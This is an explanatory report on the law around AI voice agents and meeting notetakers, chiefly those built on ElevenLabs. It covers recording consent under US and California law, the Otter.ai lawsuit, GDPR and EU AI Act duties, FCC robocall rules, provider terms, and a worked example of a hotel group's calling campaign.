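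| EU duty to mark synthetic audio | Yes | Possibly, if it sells the system under its own name | Must label deepfakes |
| US limits on calls with AI voices | Not normally | If it places the calls | Yes |

### Whose consent a recording needs

US federal law generally lets someone record a conversation if one participant agrees, including the person recording. California and some other states require everyone's agreement to record a confidential conversation. Under federal law, one person's consent isn't enough if the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains this exception through a lawsuit against the notetaker Granola. The plaintiff argues that the exception applies because Granola violated California law. If the court agrees, the same recording could break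 both state and federal law.

Suppose Priya, the architect, is in New York, where one person's consent is enough, and her client is in California. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied the state's stricter rule to calls that a brokerage had recorded in Georgia. Priya should therefore ask everyone. ElevenAI's notice to the other participants helps, because someone who stays in a meeting after a clear notice has arguably agreed to the recording. They may not have agreed to let the software company train its models on their voice, though, and that question is central to the best-known case against a notetaker.

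### The case against Otter.ai

In February 2025, Justin Brewer, a Californian, joined a Zoom meeting where Otter.ai's notetaker was running. Gizmodo's *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent* reports that he had no Otter account. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he sued the company in federal court that August, accusing it of "deceptively and surreptitiously" recording private conversations and using them to train its transcription service. The case now combines four suits.

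Otter's privacy policy says users give "explicit permission" for training by checking a box, LAist reported. But Brewer had no account, so he presumably never saw the box. Otter also argued that it only provides a service to the account holder and so can't be an outsider intercepting the conversation.

In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai proceed under federal wiretap law, California privacy law and an Illinois law on biometric data, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to revise them. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that Otter's alleged use of conversations for its own products was enough to treat the company, at this stage, as a possible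 eavesdropper. The judge decided only that the plaintiffs' account, if true, could amount to a violation. No later ruling appears to have changed this.

Courts disagree about when a supplier counts as an outsider. Some treat the supplier as an extension of its customer, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Others consider it an outsider if it is merely capable of doing so. A federal judge in California chose the capability test in a case about an AI assistant that takes pizza orders, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Under that test, a promise not to train on recordings might not protect a supplier that could still do so.

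Not every suit gets that far. Holland & Knight (2026) report that in January a court in Illinois dismissed a federal wiretap claim against the phone platform RingCentral and a dental company. Bleicher and Landis describe a July ruling for Google in a case where the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that its Gemini AI had actually accessed. The plaintiffs have since revised their complaint.

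ElevenAI notifies participants, so it is less open than Granola to the charge of invisible recording. It is unconfirmed whether ElevenLabs trains on meetings from the preview, and a team should ask before it joins. In its *Disclosure requirements* for Realtime Scribe, ElevenLabs tells developers who build their own notetakers with its live transcription to notify users beforehand that AI will process the conversation and that ElevenLabs will receive it. The sample notice also includes a request for permission to "improve our products and services".

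### Recordings and voice data in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a recording of an identifiable person, and its transcript, as personal data. It has no general rule that either one participant or all of them must consent. The company that decides why and how to record is the controller, and it must have a legal basis, tell people what it is doing and delete the data once it no longer needs it. Consent is one possible basis, but employees may not feel free to refuse, so employers often have to rely on a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. National law can be stricter. Germany, for example, makes it a crime to record someone's private speech without authorization.

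ElevenLabs would normally be a processor, meaning it handles recordings on the controller's instructions under a written contract. An integrator that can open a client's recordings is usually a processor too. If either used the recordings to train its own models, it would probably become a controller for that use and need its own legal basis.

The GDPR protects voice data more strictly when software uses it to identify someone. Labeling "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" within one meeting probably doesn't count as identification. Storing a voiceprint so that the app recognizes an employee in later meetings probably does, and the employer would then usually need that employee's explicit consent. Whether ElevenAI stores voiceprints is unconfirmed.

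### Telling people about AI and marking the audio

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that deal directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier and delayed other parts of the Act but not this one, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The exception for obvious cases may not cover a company that uses ElevenLabs' voices, because ElevenLabs designs them to sound human.

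The amendment did give some providers more time to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, while newer ones had to comply immediately. In *ElevenLabs hires OpenAI's Ashley Kramer as its first chief revenue officer*, Dina (2026) applied the December date to ElevenLabs' core product. But Eleven v4 came out in September. If it counts as a new system rather than an update, ElevenLabs had to mark v4's audio from the day it was released.

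ElevenLabs marks audio with SynthID, a watermark in the sound itself, and offers a free page, the ElevenLabs Audio Detector, where anyone can check a recording. It also uses C2PA credentials, which are signed records of where a file came from. This combination fits the European Commission's view, reported in Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, that no single technique is enough.

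On a phone call there is no file to carry the credentials, so detection depends on the watermark. Phone networks compress speech, and according to *Inside Voices*, by the telecoms company Pure IP, the evidence that watermarks survive this comes from suppliers, not independent audits. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* describes a watermark rollout that began with free users' text to speech and some paid features, and was due to reach every plan and audio product during July 2026. Whether ElevenLabs finished on time is unconfirmed. Audio from before June 2026 has no watermark, so a negative result from the detector doesn't prove that a person was speaking.

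Companies that use synthetic audio have a different duty. They must label deepfakes, which may include an advertisement in Michael Caine's licensed voice. A company must also tell callers if its agent judges from their voices whether they are angry, under the emotion recognition rules described in Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

Telnyx, which sells voice AI and phone services, confuses the duties of providers and deployers when it tells businesses that the company deploying an agent is responsible for watermarking. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice assigns marking to providers and deepfake labels to deployers, in separate sections. Signing the code gives a company a more predictable way to show that it complies. It is unconfirmed whether ElevenLabs has signed.

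Identifying the provider can be harder. The Act's definition covers anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. ElevenLabs meets this definition for its speech models. For a finished agent, the provider might be Konecta, which builds ElevenLabs' technology into its own platform, or even Fernhill, which had an integrator develop its agent. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* criticizes the Commission's guidelines for leaving the most important practical questions unanswered. Fernhill can avoid much of the argument over disclosure by having the agent say in its first sentence that it is AI.

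### Calling people in the United States

On February 8, 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Robocalls that use these voices are legal but restricted, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The FCC overstated its ruling in the headline of its announcement by calling AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal (FCC, 2024).

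Unless an exemption applies, a caller using a synthetic voice needs the prior express consent of the person called, and for telemarketing the consent must be in writing. Consent is required even if an employee controls the voice during the call, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). The caller must also identify itself and, in a telemarketing call, offer a way to opt out.

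The restrictions apply to calls that a business makes. If Fernhill had American customers, its support line wouldn't be covered because the customers call in. A Routine that phoned Omar the day after his move would be covered. He may have consented to that call by giving his number for that purpose, but that consent wouldn't extend to an offer of a new phone plan.

The ruling now carries less weight in court because the US Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the act in private lawsuits. A judge could therefore disagree that an AI voice is "artificial", though the ordinary meaning of the word makes that a risky argument for a company to rely on. It is unconfirmed whether the FCC has since amended the ruling.

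### What ElevenLabs requires and what it stores

ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents Terms* (2026), updated on October 9, require customers to tell people before a conversation that they are dealing with AI, that ElevenLabs and its service providers will process what they say, and, if the call is recorded, that it is being recorded. This applies even where no law requires it. Where the law requires consent, customers must keep proof of it for at least five years. On outbound calls, the agent must begin with the name of the business and the purpose of the call, and record any request not to be called again. Agents can't reach emergency services, so customers must also tell people how else to get help.

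The sample wording that ElevenLabs offers for phone calls doesn't fully meet these terms. In the spoken version, from ElevenLabs' *Disclosure requirements* for agents, callers hear that the call may be recorded and shared with "service providers" for quality and service improvement. Unlike the written version, it doesn't name ElevenLabs or mention training. A woman who ordered from the restaurant chain Chipotle is suing its voice agent supplier, SoundHound, over a similar omission. According to Bleicher and Landis, she argues that she was told the call "will be recorded" but not that another company would use her words for its own purposes. An integrator should therefore use fuller wording than the spoken sample.

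The company's use policy, which ElevenLabs (2026) updated on the same day, also covers people who reach its technology through a reseller or another firm's product. It still applies when a partner puts its own name on an agent. Government bodies need prior written approval, so an integrator should get it before promising an agent to a city council. ElevenLabs can suspend access for violations, and users can appeal.

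Customers are mostly responsible for deciding how long to keep transcripts. Reception, ElevenLabs' ready-made phone agent for small businesses, records and transcribes calls by default. ElevenLabs offers zero retention, redaction and a choice of storage region for some services, but not normally for Reception. A dental practice that uses Reception must delete conversations it no longer has a legal basis to keep, and must offer another way to get in touch to patients who don't want to talk to AI or be recorded. The practice may use Reception only for general tasks such as booking.

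The retention period for Memory records is unconfirmed. Murphy says the records will include constraints and upcoming occasions, which could be sensitive. If Omar asks Fernhill to avoid Tuesdays because he has dialysis, the agent might save the medical reason along with the scheduling preference. In the EU, he could ask Fernhill to give him a copy of the record or delete it, so Fernhill needs a way to find and erase what the agent has saved about one person.

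### A Portuguese hotel group calls California

Suppose a consultancy in Lisbon builds an agent for a Portuguese hotel group. The agent calls former guests in California to offer a summer discount. Both American and European rules apply, because the US calling law covers calls from abroad to people in the United States, and the hotel group is established in the EU.

The hotel group first needs to check its contact list. A discount offer is telemarketing, so each guest must have consented in writing to these calls, and an old booking isn't enough. The group also needs a legal basis under the GDPR for using the guests' details. The phone provider may have its own rules. Twilio, for example, requires telemarketers to obtain any consent required by law in every applicable jurisdiction.

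The agent could open by saying, "I'm an AI assistant calling for your hotel with a summer offer. ElevenLabs and its service providers process and record this call. Is that all right?" If these companies may also train on the call, the agent should say so. The question matters because of California's rule on recording. But the agent has to transcribe the guest's answer to know whether she refused, so some processing happens before she can agree. The consultancy can reduce the risk by saving no audio until she says yes and ending the call if she says no.

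Mistakes could cost more than the consultancy earns. US law allows damages of $500 for each unlawful call, and a court can triple them if the violation was deliberate. If the agent calls 2,000 guests and 300 of them never gave written consent, the basic damages are:

300 × $500 = $150,000

In the earlier hotel example, where the consultancy earned $96,000 in its first year, guests would probably sue the hotel group first, but they could also sue the consultancy if it ran the calling campaign. ElevenLabs' terms require its customer to cover claims and fines that ElevenLabs faces because of the agent. The consultancy is that customer if it opened the account in its own name, which is another reason to have the client hold the account.

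### Who answers for a mistake

Selling through partners can make it unclear who is responsible. The guest in California knows only the hotel group, but a consultancy, ElevenLabs, an LLM maker and a phone provider were all involved in the call. ElevenLabs gives no assurance that an agent complies with telecoms law, and it leaves customers to deal directly with LLM makers over those companies' terms. If the agent fails to mention the recording, the hotel group may blame the consultancy's prompt, and the consultancy may blame ElevenLabs' sample wording.

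Contracts can settle much of this in advance. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* advises companies to let suppliers use their data only for the company's own purposes and to forbid training on it without explicit consent. ElevenLabs' terms clearly make its customers responsible for notice and consent, as do the *Terms of Service* of LiveKit, a rival platform. Partner Academy could teach partners these rules as part of certification, and a Marketplace review could reject agents that don't disclose that they are AI, but neither is confirmed.

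The case for contracts is convincing for the firms themselves, because a contract decides which of them pays. But it doesn't bind a guest who never signed it, and Otter failed to get the main claims dismissed by arguing that it served only the account holder. A promise to cover losses also depends on the firm's ability to pay, and a small consultancy may not have $150,000. Certification would have helped the 300 guests only if someone had compared the contact list with the consent records before the first call. ElevenLabs' terms don't divide that work between the consultancy and the hotel group, so the contract between those two should name the person who checks the list and give her the authority to stop the campaign.
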